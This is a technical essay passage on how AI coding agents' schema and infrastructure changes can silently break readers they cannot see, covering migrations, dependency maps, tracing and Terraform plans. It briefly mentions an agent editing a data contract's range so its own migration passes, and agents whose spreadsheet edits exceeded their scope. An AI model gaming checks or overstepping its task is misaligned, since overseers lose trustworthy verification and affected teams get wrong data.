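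Many applications have no views for the database to protect. *An Empirical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Schema and Code* (Qiu, Li and Su) traced the schemas of ten popular open-source applications, including MediaWiki and Joomla, up to 2012. It found no views or stored code in the databases, and only three projects had changed enforced links between tables. A company's data warehouse usually has many more views. But in both kinds of database, dashboards, exports and analysts' laptops appear only as logins that send queries.

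### Which readers get an error?

| Change | Who gets an error | Who gets wrong results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a column | Queries that use the old name | Queries where the old name also fits a column of another table |
| Drop a column | Queries that name it | Programs that read an exported file by column position |
| Change a column's type | Code that needs the old type | Queries that still run but sort or compare differently, such as "10" before "9" |
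| Add a constraint (a rule for new rows) | Programs that write rows the rule forbids | Reports that miss the rejected rows |
| Change what the values mean | Nobody | Every reader that nobody updates |

A reader fails only when it next runs, so a quarterly report can hit any of these errors up to three months after the schema change.

Renaming looks safe because it usually causes an error, but there are exceptions. Suppose a clean-up job runs this command every night:

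```
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts)
```

Suppose a job deletes orders whose `customer_id` appears in the `closed_accounts` table, using an inner query to select the IDs. An agent renames that table's `customer_id` column to `account_id`, but the inner query still selects `customer_id`. SQL allows an inner query to use columns from the outer one, so the database uses `customer_id` from `orders` instead. If `closed_accounts` contains at least one row, the condition is then true for every order that has a customer, and the job deletes all of those orders.

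Changing a column's type often causes an error one step away from the change. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes a column that changes from whole numbers to decimals. The SQL step that reads it still runs, but the Python step after it requires whole numbers and breaks. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) reports that the symptom of a pipeline failure usually appears several steps downstream of its cause. In nine of the ten applications that Qiu and colleagues studied, developers changed column types more often than they dropped and renamed columns combined. But some of these changes were trivial. One revision of the shop software PrestaShop, which rewrote `INTEGER` as `INT(10)`, accounts for 26% of that project's schema changes.

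A new constraint mainly affects programs that write to the database. If an agent makes the phone number required, the database may reject rows from a script that loads orders from an outside marketplace. Someone will probably investigate if the script stops with an error, but if it skips the rejected rows and continues, the marketplace's orders disappear from every report.

### Cents and dollars

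Suppose the `amount` column in the shop's `orders` table holds whole cents. In September the shop takes 1,200 orders averaging $45, so that month's amounts add up to 5,400,000. The finance team's revenue report divides the sum by 100 and shows $54,000.

A developer asks an agent to store prices in dollars. The agent divides every value in the column by 100, changes the type to a decimal number with two places, updates the application and runs its tests, which pass. The revenue report still divides by 100:

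54,000 / 100 = $540

The report gives no error because the query is still valid and the column still holds numbers.

A hundredfold drop can go unnoticed because the agent converted the old orders too. Revenue for every earlier month shrinks by the same factor, so a chart of monthly growth looks the same as before. The shop may also be a small part of a larger total. If the company's other sales are $2,000,000, the reported total falls from $2,054,000 to $2,000,540, a 2.6% drop that could pass for an ordinary bad month. Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, contrasts a crash, which people notice at once, with a wrong revenue figure that they find a quarter later, though this delay is an illustration and not a measurement.

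If the report's query is in the finance team's own repository, the agent cannot access it. If an employee instead does the division by hand in a private spreadsheet, the dependency is not recorded.

The agent could have avoided the silent error by changing the column's name along with its meaning. If it had stored the dollar values in a new column called `amount_dollars` and dropped `amount`, the report would have failed with an error on its next run.

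Automatic repair can undo that protection. A tool that fixes broken pipelines might detect that `amount_dollars` has replaced `amount` and update the name in the report's query, but leave the division by 100. The query would then run without an error and return a wrong number. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) points out that a column's name and meaning can change at the same time, and recommends adapting to the name first and then to the meaning.

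### Expand and contract

The standard way to avoid an abrupt change is the *expand-and-contract* method, which keeps the old and new forms side by side for a while. For the shop's prices, it has five steps:

1. Add the new form. The agent adds an empty `amount_dollars` column and leaves `amount` alone.
2. Write both. The application records each new order in cents and dollars, and then a script fills in the dollar values of old orders, which engineers call a *backfill*.
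3. Move the readers. Their owners change each report and program to use `amount_dollars`.
4. Confirm that no one reads the old form.
5. Remove `amount`.

Microsoft (2026) illustrates the first step on its Azure SQL blog with a column of full names that developers want to split into first and last names. The new columns must allow empty values at first because existing rows have no data in them yet. In the second step, the application must start writing both columns before the backfill runs. Otherwise, orders that arrived between the two would have no dollar value.

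Steps 1 to 3 involve only the readers the agent knows about, K(x) in the earlier model. A report the agent doesn't know about still divides cents by 100 and stays correct. Everyone can also go back to the old column if the new one turns out to be wrong.

Step 5 affects all remaining readers, including unknown ones, so its safety depends on step 4. Prisma's database toolkit guide, *Expand-and-contract migrations*, tells users to remove the old column "once nothing reads it". Liquibase's *expand contract pattern* requires every consumer to have moved to the new structure first. An agent can easily confirm that no code in its repository uses `amount`, but this doesn't show that readers outside the repository have stopped using it.

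If step 4 misses the revenue report, the report at least fails with an error. But if the agent then renames `amount_dollars` to `amount` for tidiness before the report next runs, the query runs without an error and shows $540. Old names should not be reused until every possible reader has had a chance to fail.

An unknown program that *writes* to the old column causes problems earlier than one that only reads it. Suppose a support script records refunds only in `amount`. Once the readers move to `amount_dollars`, they miss those refunds, so 30 refunds of $45 would inflate September's revenue by $1,350. The database can prevent this with a *trigger*, a stored rule that copies every change from one column to the other, whichever program makes it.

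Backfilling a new column can also cause problems. PlanetScale, a database company, describes adding a column as generally low-risk, which is true for ordinary queries. But filling the column for a million old orders may send a million events through the change feed, and a subscriber that treats every event as a new sale would count those orders again.

Programs written by agents often mishandle repeated data. Kothari had 11 models write data pipelines for 40 tasks and ran each pipeline once on clean data, where 86% to 100% passed, depending on the model. He then delivered the same records late, twice, out of order, after a crash or as a backfill. Of the pipelines that had passed the first check, between 7.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 79.2% (Codestral) now produced a wrong table without an error. The models handled repeated records worst. When the schema gained a column instead, every faulty pipeline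 crashed rather than producing a wrong table. But with only 40 tasks, the true rate of silent failures could still be about 7.5%.

### Two versions at once

Expand-and-contract also protects the application the agent is updating. When an application runs on several servers, the old and new versions usually run at the same time for a few minutes during each release. If an agent renames a column and updates the code in one step, the servers still running the old code will query a column that no longer exists.

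*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) analyses a harder version of this problem in F1, the database behind Google's advertising business. Hundreds of servers share the same stored data, but each keeps its own copy of the schema and switches to a new one at a slightly different time.

Suppose a migration adds an *index*, a sorted list that speeds up searches. A server with the new schema adds an order and its index entry. A server with the old schema then deletes the order but leaves the entry, because the old schema doesn't include the index. A search that reads only the index will now return an order that doesn't exist, even after all the servers have switched to the new schema.

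The paper calls a change from schema S₁ to S₂ *consistency-preserving* if every operation under either schema leaves the data valid under both. It proves that adding or dropping a table, column or index in one step never meets this condition. The remedy is to go through intermediate states:

absent → delete-only → write-only → (backfill) → public

In the delete-only state, servers remove index entries but don't create or read them. While servers are moving into this state, no server creates entries, so no entries can be left behind. When some servers move on to write-only and start creating entries, the rest can already delete them. A background process then adds entries for older orders, and servers start reading the index only after it finishes. To drop an index, F1 goes through the states in reverse.

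The proof requires that at most two neighbouring schema versions are in use at any time. F1 has no list of its running servers, so it can't check whether each one has switched. Every server holds a *lease* on its schema that lasts a few minutes, and a server that can't renew its lease shuts down. F1 also blocks writes based on an expired lease. If Google issues at most one new schema per lease period, no server can fall two versions behind. A typical change without a backfill takes 10 to 20 minutes.

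Rae and colleagues found two subtle bugs in Google's production system while working out the proof. The method slows the database. In ten weeks of logs, the median write took 179 milliseconds during schema changes and 107 at other times, but the median query was only 3.5% slower.

The guarantee covers the stored data but not how readers interpret it. The paper's definition of valid data specifies which values must exist but not whether a number is in cents or dollars, and F1 doesn't rewrite queries to fit a new schema. If a migration converts a column from cents to dollars, a revenue report that still divides by 100 would be wrong even if the migration ran correctly.

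F1's lease suggests a way to deal with unknown readers. The shop has no list of the people who read its orders table, just as F1 has no list of servers. It could let permission to read `amount` expire every month, so anyone who still needed the column would have to ask again. The shop then wouldn't have to find its readers before changing the column, but the requests would annoy people, and someone who runs a yearly report might not ask in time.

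### Can the remaining readers be found?

An agent can learn from earlier migrations in the same repository. Qiu and colleagues describe how MediaWiki's developers twice added a column to the table of blocked users and made similar edits to the same PHP file each time. An agent about to change that table could look up which code changed last time. But in a manual check of 146 revisions that changed a schema, about 27% offered no such guidance, because the related code had changed in a different revision or the code that changed alongside the schema was unrelated to it. Vassiliadis, Shehaj and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Source and Schema Evolution*, likewise found that schema and code progressed in step in only a small number of 195 projects.

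A schema change usually requires few code edits. The median was below ten lines in every project, but averages ranged from 7 to 120 lines across projects, and a few changes accounted for most of the work.

People often avoid having to update dependent code by leaving the schema as it is. Vassiliadis, Zarras and Skoulis (2016) found that databases tend towards rigidity, and attributed this to the effect that a schema change has on the surrounding code. Agents make editing that code much easier, so teams may become bolder about migrations, even though readers outside the repository are as hard to find as before.

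*Query logs* record which login sent which query and when, so they can reveal an analyst whose saved query appears in no repository. None of the other methods described here can find such a reader unless she registers herself. But a log goes back only so far. If it keeps 30 days and a report runs once a quarter, the chance that the report appears in it is

30 / 91 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

For a yearly report, it is 8%. Logs can also make an unused column appear to be in use, because the nightly export reads every column whether or not anyone uses the copy. The export uses a single login, so the logs don't show who uses the warehouse. If the finance team's query asks only for the sum of `amount` and the dashboard then divides it by 100, the log doesn't show the division.

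*Data lineage*, a map of which data each table and report comes from, can continue past the export only if it follows the data from one programming language to another. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) uses 50 scripts in use at Microsoft, written in SQL, C# and Python. A tool that parses only SQL could not trace the data past the first Python step. Even a complete trace through the code ends when someone downloads a file and opens it in a spreadsheet.

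A *data contract* is a written promise by the owner of some data about its columns and types, and sometimes its permitted values, in a form that a program can check. A check can block a migration that breaks the promise, even if the owner doesn't know who reads the data. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), which describes its authors' own system, treats contracts like the types in a programming language. In its example, one pipeline step drops a column that the next step still refers to. Without a contract check, this causes an error only when the pipeline runs.

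A contract that only requires `amount` to be a number would not catch the change from cents to dollars. If the contract also stated the unit, a careful agent could notice the problem, but a program can't check a unit by looking at a number. A range is easier to check. If the contract requires the average order to be between 1,000 and 20,000, the check fails when the average drops from 4,500 to 45. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and an agent that can edit the contract may adjust the range to make its migration pass. Readers may also depend on something the contract doesn't guarantee, as Hyrum's law predicts.

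### What have agents been tested on?

Several research teams tested agents on databases and data pipelines in 2025 and 2026, but none of the tests described here measured whether an agent's schema change harmed readers outside its project.

The closest study is *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents 50 existing SQL pipelines to modify for new business requirements. On average, a task required creating about four tables and editing about eight. GPT-5, the best model tested, produced a fully correct result for 20% of the tasks, given eight attempts at each.

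The test also shows how errors spread. In a related set of 30 tasks, agents built pipelines from scratch. GPT-5 scored 62 out of 100 when the graders gave each step correct input, but only 31 when a step counted only if everything upstream was also correct. Current models would probably do better. However, all the graded steps belong to a pipeline the agent can see, so missing one would be an oversight. The test includes no readers outside the agent's view, such as a dashboard in another team's repository.

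Other tests cover different parts of the problem. *EvoSchema* (2026) renames and removes columns and tables, then tests whether a model can write correct SQL for the new schema, so the model is the reader, not the one making the change. For *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), researchers used coding agents to help move 21 databases to a different storage format and reported no data loss, but that result doesn't show what would have happened to a report built for the old format. *DV-World* (2026) is more relevant because it analyzes agents that edit spreadsheets and charts. Some of their edits went beyond the intended scope, and the agents didn't check the downstream effects.

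A direct test would give an agent a migration while hiding a set of readers from it, much as Gupta and colleagues hid business rules from theirs. Graders would then run those readers over a simulated quarter and compare the figures they produce with the correct ones.

The graders would need to count crashes and wrong figures separately. When Kothari warned one model about repeated and late data, its silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. The share of pipelines with either failure fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. A single failure rate would have made the warning look almost useless, although most finance teams would much rather have a report crash than show the wrong revenue.

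## How complete can a map of dependencies be?

An agent with a full list of the software that reads a database column could warn the owners of that software before changing the column. Engineers try to produce such lists with a *dependency graph*, a map of components, such as functions, services or tables, with arrows from each component to the ones it relies on. Following the arrows backwards from a component leads to everything that a change to it could affect. The map's quality is measured by its *recall*, the share of real dependencies that it contains, and its *precision*, the share of its arrows that are real.

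Nobody has a complete list of the dependencies in a large system, so researchers usually check a map against what happens when the system runs. If one function calls another during a run and the map doesn't show the call, the map is incomplete. Researchers can't use this method to count the dependencies missing from the map for code that never ran.

### Reading the code

A tool can map dependencies by reading every code file and working out which function each call refers to. The result is a *static call graph*, "static" because the tool doesn't run the program. The tool can add packages by reading manifests and lockfiles, and infrastructure tools draw similar graphs from the files that describe the infrastructure. A static graph can include code that runs only once a year, which people watching the system would probably miss.

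The method fails where the code doesn't directly name what it calls. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores the text "Target" in a variable and then uses the variable to look up the class with that name. A human reader can easily see that the program needs `Target`, but OPAL, an analysis tool for Java, finds the class only if its name is written in the call itself. OPAL therefore leaves out the dependency and prints no warning. Python has less visible cases, such as a `with` block, which opens a resource and closes it again, and can run two functions that the code never mentions.

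Recall varies widely between languages and tools. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) measured a median of 88% on Java programs, but several newer results are much lower. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites a study in which static tools missed 61% of the functions that Android apps executed. It also cites a comparison on 39 Python projects, from *DyPyBench* (2024), where the static graphs contained only 49% of the calls that ran. Most of the missing Python calls went to built-in types, such as lists, which agents don't edit, so the 49% figure overstates the problem for an agent.

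In a more worrying experiment of their own, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used a tool called Joern to find which functions two Python programs could reach from their starting points, then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, Joern found a path to only 11 of 134 functions, but the program executed 113 of the other 123. In the second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. The researchers chose programs on which Joern disagreed with a handmade graph, so these rates don't apply to Python programs in general.

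Reading code helps most with overlooked dependents, because the tool can't include code that it isn't allowed to open.

### Asking the owners

A company can ask each team to list the services and data it relies on, and keep the answers in a shared catalogue. This is the only one of the four methods that can record why somebody needs something. The accountant who copies figures from an exported file can register herself, and an agent that checks the catalogue can then see that she needs those figures every quarter.

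A declared list of dependencies omits any that its author forgot or never knew about. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) notes that documentation describes the intended interactions between services but may miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs. Descriptions can also become outdated as systems change.

Careful experts miss dependencies too. Researchers made the asciinema graph by hand, spending about ten hours on each project. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski recorded the calls between the functions in that graph, 34 of 145 were missing from it. The researchers may not have meant to include 22 of these, such as calls hidden in `with` blocks, but they still missed the other 12. The Sublist3r graph lacked 21 of 87 calls.

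The largest study of declared links concerns *software bills of materials* (SBOMs), which list the packages in a piece of software. US government guidance requires them to state which package relies on which. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined 77,092 SBOMs from public repositories. About 53% left out these relationships, and another 9% declared a graph in which most components had no links. A single automated project had produced nearly half of the files, but 54% of the rest were still uninformative. Software tools write most SBOMs, and whether an SBOM had links depended strongly on the tool that produced it, so the gaps reflect the tools more than forgetful owners.

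### Watching the system run

Large online services often consist of hundreds or thousands of small programs called *microservices*, which call one another over a network. The first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, which each service passes on with its own calls. A collector uses the identifier to join the services' records into a *trace*, the history of one request. Many traces can be combined into a map, with an arrow between any two services where one called the other.

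Traces can reveal dependents in repositories that the agent cannot open, because they record calls regardless of who owns the code. But they include only calls made during the recording. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics* mapped a small demonstration shop from its traces and found between 22 and 30 links, depending on the run, with a median of 23. If all 30 links existed throughout, the median run revealed about 77% of them.

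Storing every trace would be expensive, so companies usually keep a sample. If they keep a share p of requests at random, and n requests use a link, the chance that the link appears in no stored trace is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 100,

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

About 3,000 requests have to use the link to give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The number of calls within a request doesn't matter, because the sampling decision covers the whole request. A nightly job that makes 10,000 calls as part of one request has the same 0.1% chance of appearing in the map as a job that makes a single call.

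Some samples cover a much smaller share of requests. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, USENIX 2023) examined 6.5 million traces from one day in December 2022. One of its three groups of requests, which concerned advertisements, had a sampling rate of 0.01%. At that rate, about 30,000 requests have to use a link before it has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

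The Meta researchers built the overall map from logs of communication between services rather than from sampled traces. On 21 December 2022 the company had 18,500 active services and 393,622 links between them, although the paper's summary gives the number of links as "over 180,000". Half of the services had at most four direct callers. These figures are nearly four years old, and the study shows that such a map goes out of date quickly. Over 22 months, Meta deployed 180,000 new service names and retired about 90% of them. Many belonged to short-lived machine-learning models, but 7.7% of ordinary services also disappeared within a week.

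### Gaps that longer recording doesn't fill

Some traces stop early because a service lacks tracing code, a limit cuts off the recording, or the system loses a record. In Meta's traces of the service that ranks posts, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended at a service the researchers couldn't identify. Most traces were too shallow for this to matter. But an agent that changes a service deep in the system is likely to find fewer of that service's callers in the traces than if it changed a service near the surface.

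Alibaba's traces have similar gaps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* that the calls for a request in Alibaba's traces form something close to a tree, with many services as hot spots. Alibaba has published two sets of traces: 20 million from 12 hours in 2021, and an estimated 13 billion from 13 days in 2022. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, audited the first set and 12 hours of the second. Of the traces they checked, at least one whole call was missing in 35% of those from 2021 and 11% of those from 2022.

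The auditors could detect these losses because each call has a number that shows its position. If a trace contains calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1, call 0.2.1 must have existed. This method can't detect a loss at the beginning or end of a path, so the true shares are probably higher. The auditors could fully connect 84% of the 2021 traces and 99% of those from 2022 by using other information in the records.

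A call missing from one trace may appear in the next, so an 11% loss doesn't mean that the map lacks 11% of its arrows. Systematic gaps are worse because keeping more traces doesn't fill them. Suppose a service puts a task in a queue, and the program that takes it out doesn't receive the request's identifier. The task still runs, but its later calls always look like new requests with no origin.

Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services (59%) at TikTok in July 2025. They also inspected 1,088 calls with no apparent origin and found that only 15.6% were parts of a request that had lost its identifier. More than half, such as calls for periodic maintenance, were either not caused by a user's request or deliberately separate from one. A program that connected every orphaned call to a likely request would therefore add many false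 dependencies to the map. The researchers built a system of AI agents to investigate and repair the breaks. By their own measurement, the rate of breaks that needed action fell from 20% to 9% over 112 days.

Network traffic can reveal services whose owners never added tracing, because a program on each machine can record which addresses exchange data. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken et al., 2025) explains why these addresses can mislead. Containers on different machines may both have the address 172.17.0.2, and each machine replaces it with its own address when sending data out. The paper's tool, Ripple, instead attaches an identifier to one packet of each connection. It found every link in most of nine test scenarios, although the test systems had only 16 to 34 links each.

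Another tool recovered all 32 links among 20 services within three minutes, according to *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026). The researchers wrote the test system and sent traffic evenly to every service, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence about rarely used links. A network map also shows only that two services communicate, not which of them needs the database column an agent is about to drop.

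An *access log* records requests to the component that somebody is about to change. If a file server logs every request, the log can identify the server's direct users without their cooperation, and it may be the only trace of the accountant's downloads. Like a database's query log, it can miss jobs that rarely run and doesn't show what people do with the data.

### Following data through queries

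Data lineage comes from the queries that people and programs send to a database. A tool collects the queries, works out which columns each one reads and writes, and draws the arrows. For example, the online shop might run this query every month:

```
INSERT INTO monthly_sales (month, total)
SELECT month, SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid' GROUP BY month
```

The tool records that `monthly_sales.total` relies on `orders.amount`. If a dashboard's query reads `monthly_sales.total`, the tool can show that the dashboard relies on `orders.amount`, even though the query never mentions that column. A tool that only reads code may miss queries that a program assembles while it runs, but query logs include them.

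The `status` column is easier to overlook. The query uses its values to select orders but doesn't copy them anywhere. If an agent changes "paid" to "settled", the query finds no matching orders and adds nothing to the sales table, without raising an error. A lineage tool that follows only copied values would not warn the agent.

### How missing arrows add up

An agent often needs to know about dependents several steps away. Suppose a map contains each real arrow with probability r, independently of the others. If a dependent is k steps away along a single path, the agent can find it only if all k arrows are there, which has probability rᵏ. With r = 0.9 and k = 4,

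0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

A map with 90% of the arrows would therefore miss about a third of the dependents at that distance. If a second, separate path of the same length led to a dependent, the chance of finding it would rise to 88%.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a test that found a similar decline in the recall of PyCG, the Python tool that also made the graphs in *DyPyBench*. Recall was 76% when the researchers examined every function separately, but 61% when they followed chains of calls from the start of the program.

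In real programs, some missing calls matter much more than others. In asciinema, adding four of them to the map connected 50 of the 113 functions that Joern had wrongly declared unreachable. Running a program once and adding the calls it makes can therefore repair much of a static map. The two methods tend to miss different calls, since reading code misses indirect calls and observation misses rare ones. Both could still miss an indirect call that happens once a year. If one method found 70% of the calls, the other found 60%, and their misses were independent, together they would find 88%.

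### What does a missing arrow mean?

If the map shows no path leading to a component, an agent may conclude that nothing relies on it. That conclusion is safe only if the map is complete, and most maps include no information about whether they are. The main SBOM format has a field for declaring completeness, but only 59 of the 61,691 SBOMs in that format used it.

Zięba-Kozarzewski tested a system for ranking security flaws on 18 SBOMs. When the system treated a missing path as proof that the program couldn't reach a package, it hid 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging package. Treating the missing path as "unknown" brought them back. The example is small and comes from the researcher's own system, but an agent deciding whether to delete a package would make the same mistake.

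It is hard to know where to write "unknown" on the map. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried using simple signs of trouble, such as a function with no arrows at all or one with a name that Python usually calls automatically. Their rule flagged 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts for asciinema and 15 of the 19 for Sublist3r. It flagged none of the five wrong verdicts that concerned security warnings.

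Rafieian and colleagues got further by studying why the tools fail. They collected 1,459 calls that ran but were missing from the graphs of three Java tools. A language model proposed causes, and the researchers' system accepted a cause only after the failure was reproduced in a small test program and two other checks passed. The system then added a warning where the call was lost in the tool's code. On programs it had not used for this work, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps. An agent could read the code around each warning instead of relying on the map there.

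### When the map marks everything

The easiest way to avoid missing a dependent is to draw an arrow wherever one might exist. In *Total Recall?*, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on Batik, a Java library for drawing images. OPAL's simplest method, which includes every function that a call could refer to given the types involved, produced about 5 million arrows. They covered 93.1% of the observed calls, but only 0.9% of the arrows matched one. A stricter method produced about 129,000 arrows, which covered 58.2% of the observed calls, and 21.6% of the arrows matched one.

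By these figures, the broader map contained about 17,000 more of the observed calls, but also nearly 4.9 million more arrows that no run had confirmed, or almost 300 for each extra call. Some of these arrows are probably real, because the test runs covered only part of the library.

The stricter method can also fail completely. On Xerces, a library for reading XML files, a single indirect call caused every version of the method to produce an empty graph of the library's core.

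A small example shows why high recall isn't enough. Suppose a company has 200 components, 10 of which rely on a column that an agent wants to change. The agent has time to check 15 components, and each dependent component it doesn't check breaks with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

| Map | Components listed | Real dependents listed | Recall | Precision | Dependents checked | Chance of a surprise |
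|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 97% |
| Narrow | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% | 6 | 76% |
| Medium | 12 | 9 | 90% | 75% | 9 | 30% |
| Broad | 150 | 10 | 100% | 7% | about 1 | 96% |

The first row assumes that an agent without a map checks nothing. The broad map contains every dependent, but an agent that picks 15 of the map's 150 entries at random will check only one real dependent on average, which is hardly better than having no map. If the agent could check all 150, the broad map would be the best of the three, because no dependent would remain unknown.

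The right balance therefore depends on the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs c, a breakage costs L, and an unchecked dependent breaks with probability b. Checking a component is worthwhile if the probability q that it really is a dependent satisfies

q > c / (b × L).

With b = 0.3 and L = $500, a $2 check pays off for any component with more than a 1.3% chance of being a dependent. If the check requires interrupting a colleague and costs $50, the threshold rises to 33%. Agents read code quickly and cheaply, so they can use much broader maps than people can, as long as the answer is in code they can open. For dependents that are out of reach or unrecorded, the agent usually has to ask someone, and people soon lose patience with a long list of doubtful names.

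Even a perfectly accurate map can show that a change might affect most services. At Meta, the service with the most callers stores the credentials that other services use. It had 14,084 callers, about three quarters of all services. An agent changing this service gains little from a list of all its callers. It would do better to work out which kinds of request the change affects and apply the change to a small share of callers first.

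## What does an infrastructure plan show before a change, and what does it leave out?

Many teams rent servers, networks and databases from a cloud provider and describe them in text files, which a tool uses to create and change the real ones. Engineers call this *infrastructure as code*. The tool can draw a dependency graph from these files. It can also print a *plan*, which lists what it would create, alter, replace or destroy, so an agent can check the list before anything changes. But the plan covers only the tool's own actions, and a service that those actions would break may not be listed.

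### How Terraform makes a plan

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most widely used of these tools. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put its market share at 62%. Besides the description, Terraform needs a *state file*, which records the real resources it manages. If the description contains a server named `foo`, the state file records that `foo` is the server with the AWS identifier i-abcd1234. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used labels attached to the resources instead of a state file, but some resources can't carry labels.

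As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, Terraform starts from what already exists and works out the actions that would make it match the description. In more detail:

1. It reads the description.
2. It reads the state file.
3. It asks the cloud provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file and updates its record. This is the *refresh*.
4. It compares the description with the updated record.
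5. It puts the necessary actions in order. If a server's entry refers to a network's entry, Terraform creates the network first, and it deletes the two in the opposite order.
6. It prints the list of actions.

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform creates a resource that is in the description but not in the state file, and destroys one that is in the state file but not in the description. If a resource is in both but a setting differs, Terraform updates it, or destroys and recreates it when the provider can't change that setting on an existing resource. The comparison leaves out any resource that is in neither place, even if it runs in the same cloud account.

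A plan can be very informative about the resources it covers. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, a developer changes one secret value, and the plan shows that Terraform will destroy a resource and create a new one. It also marks the setting that forces the replacement. An agent expecting a small update would learn this in time to stop.

A plan can also go out of date. If an agent makes a plan, waits for approval and then tells Terraform to proceed, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the approved one if someone has changed the infrastructure in the meantime. If the agent saves the plan to a file and applies that file, Terraform performs only the actions in it. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation before applying a saved plan, so someone has to review it first.

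Other tools have similar previews. AWS's CloudFormation offers *change sets*, which list the resources it would add, modify, replace or remove. By default, it compares the new description with the last one it deployed, without checking the live resources. Pulumi lets engineers write the description in an ordinary programming language. Its `preview` command runs that program and compares the result with Pulumi's own state, which it refreshes first only if the user asks. For Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, `kubectl diff` compares each live object with what it would become, but only for objects in the files the user supplies.

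### A correct plan that breaks a job

Suppose an agent works on an online shop's ordering system, which runs on a server in AWS. The server belongs to a *security group*, a set of firewall rules with the identifier sg-0a1b. The agent renames the group from "orders" to "orders-prod" to match the company's naming rules. AWS can't rename an existing security group, so Terraform has to replace it. The team has set Terraform to create the new group before it destroys the old one. In shortened form, the plan is:

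```
+/- aws_security_group.orders    must be replaced (name changed)
~   aws_instance.orders_server   group: sg-0a1b -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Every line of the plan is correct. Terraform creates the new group, moves the server into it and deletes sg-0a1b. The plan lists the server because the server's entry in the description refers to the group's entry.

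A script in the finance team's repository starts a temporary server at 2 a.m. every night, copies the day's orders and shuts the server down. The script gets the right firewall rules by putting the server in an AWS security group, and its author hardcoded the group's identifier, sg-0a1b. The agent carries out the plan in the afternoon, when no temporary server exists. At 2 a.m. AWS returns an error because the group no longer exists, and the finance team has no new orders in the morning.

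If the agent had made the change while the temporary server was running, AWS would have refused to delete the group because the server was still using it. The change would have stopped partway, but the agent would have known that somebody else relied on the group.

The agent can't access the finance script, and searching the shop's repository for sg-0a1b would find nothing. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, might help. It records requests to AWS, including each request to start a server, so an agent with access to the log could search it for sg-0a1b and find that the same login uses the group every night.

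### What a plan leaves out

| Missing from the plan | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources that someone created by hand | A test database that an engineer set up on AWS's website | An inventory of the whole account |
| Resources in other state files | Another team's servers on a shared network | The other team's state file |
| Links written as plain text | A group's identifier in a script | A search of every repository, or the provider's log |
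| Programs that use a resource while they run | A phone app that connects to the database | Access logs and network traffic |
| Values that exist only after the change | The address of a replacement server | Nothing, until Terraform has created the server |

People who use Terraform still change infrastructure by hand. In interviews at a large cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard that engineers bypass Terraform to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or turn on extra logging while they look for a bug. These changes cause *drift*, a difference between the described or recorded infrastructure and what actually exists.

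The plan shows drift in a managed resource as a change to undo. Suppose an engineer ends an outage by giving a database more memory but doesn't update the description. A week later, an agent adds a label to the same database. The plan now includes both the new label and a reduction in memory. It doesn't show why the memory differs from the description, so the agent might mistake the reduction for a harmless correction and apply both changes. Terraform's "refresh-only" mode can accept outside changes into the state file, but someone also has to update the description, or the next ordinary plan will include the reduction again.

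A Terraform plan leaves out resources in other state files, even if their owners use Terraform correctly. HashiCorp recommends breaking very large configurations into smaller ones that engineers can apply separately. This limits how much a single mistaken command can destroy, but it also removes links between resources from the plan. If a company divided 100 resources equally among five state files, and links ran between random pairs, only about 19% of the links would stay within one file. Teams normally split their systems where there are fewest links, so the real loss should be smaller. But the links between files usually connect different teams' resources, and an agent is least likely to know about those.

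A plan can miss a dependency even between two resources in the same description if one identifies the other by a typed identifier instead of a reference. According to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*, Terraform links two resources when one's entry refers to the other's, or when an engineer declares the dependency explicitly. If the description of the orders server had contained the text "sg-0a1b" instead of a reference to the group, the plan would have shown the group's replacement but no change to the server. An agent can fix this before making the change by searching the description for typed identifiers and replacing them with references.

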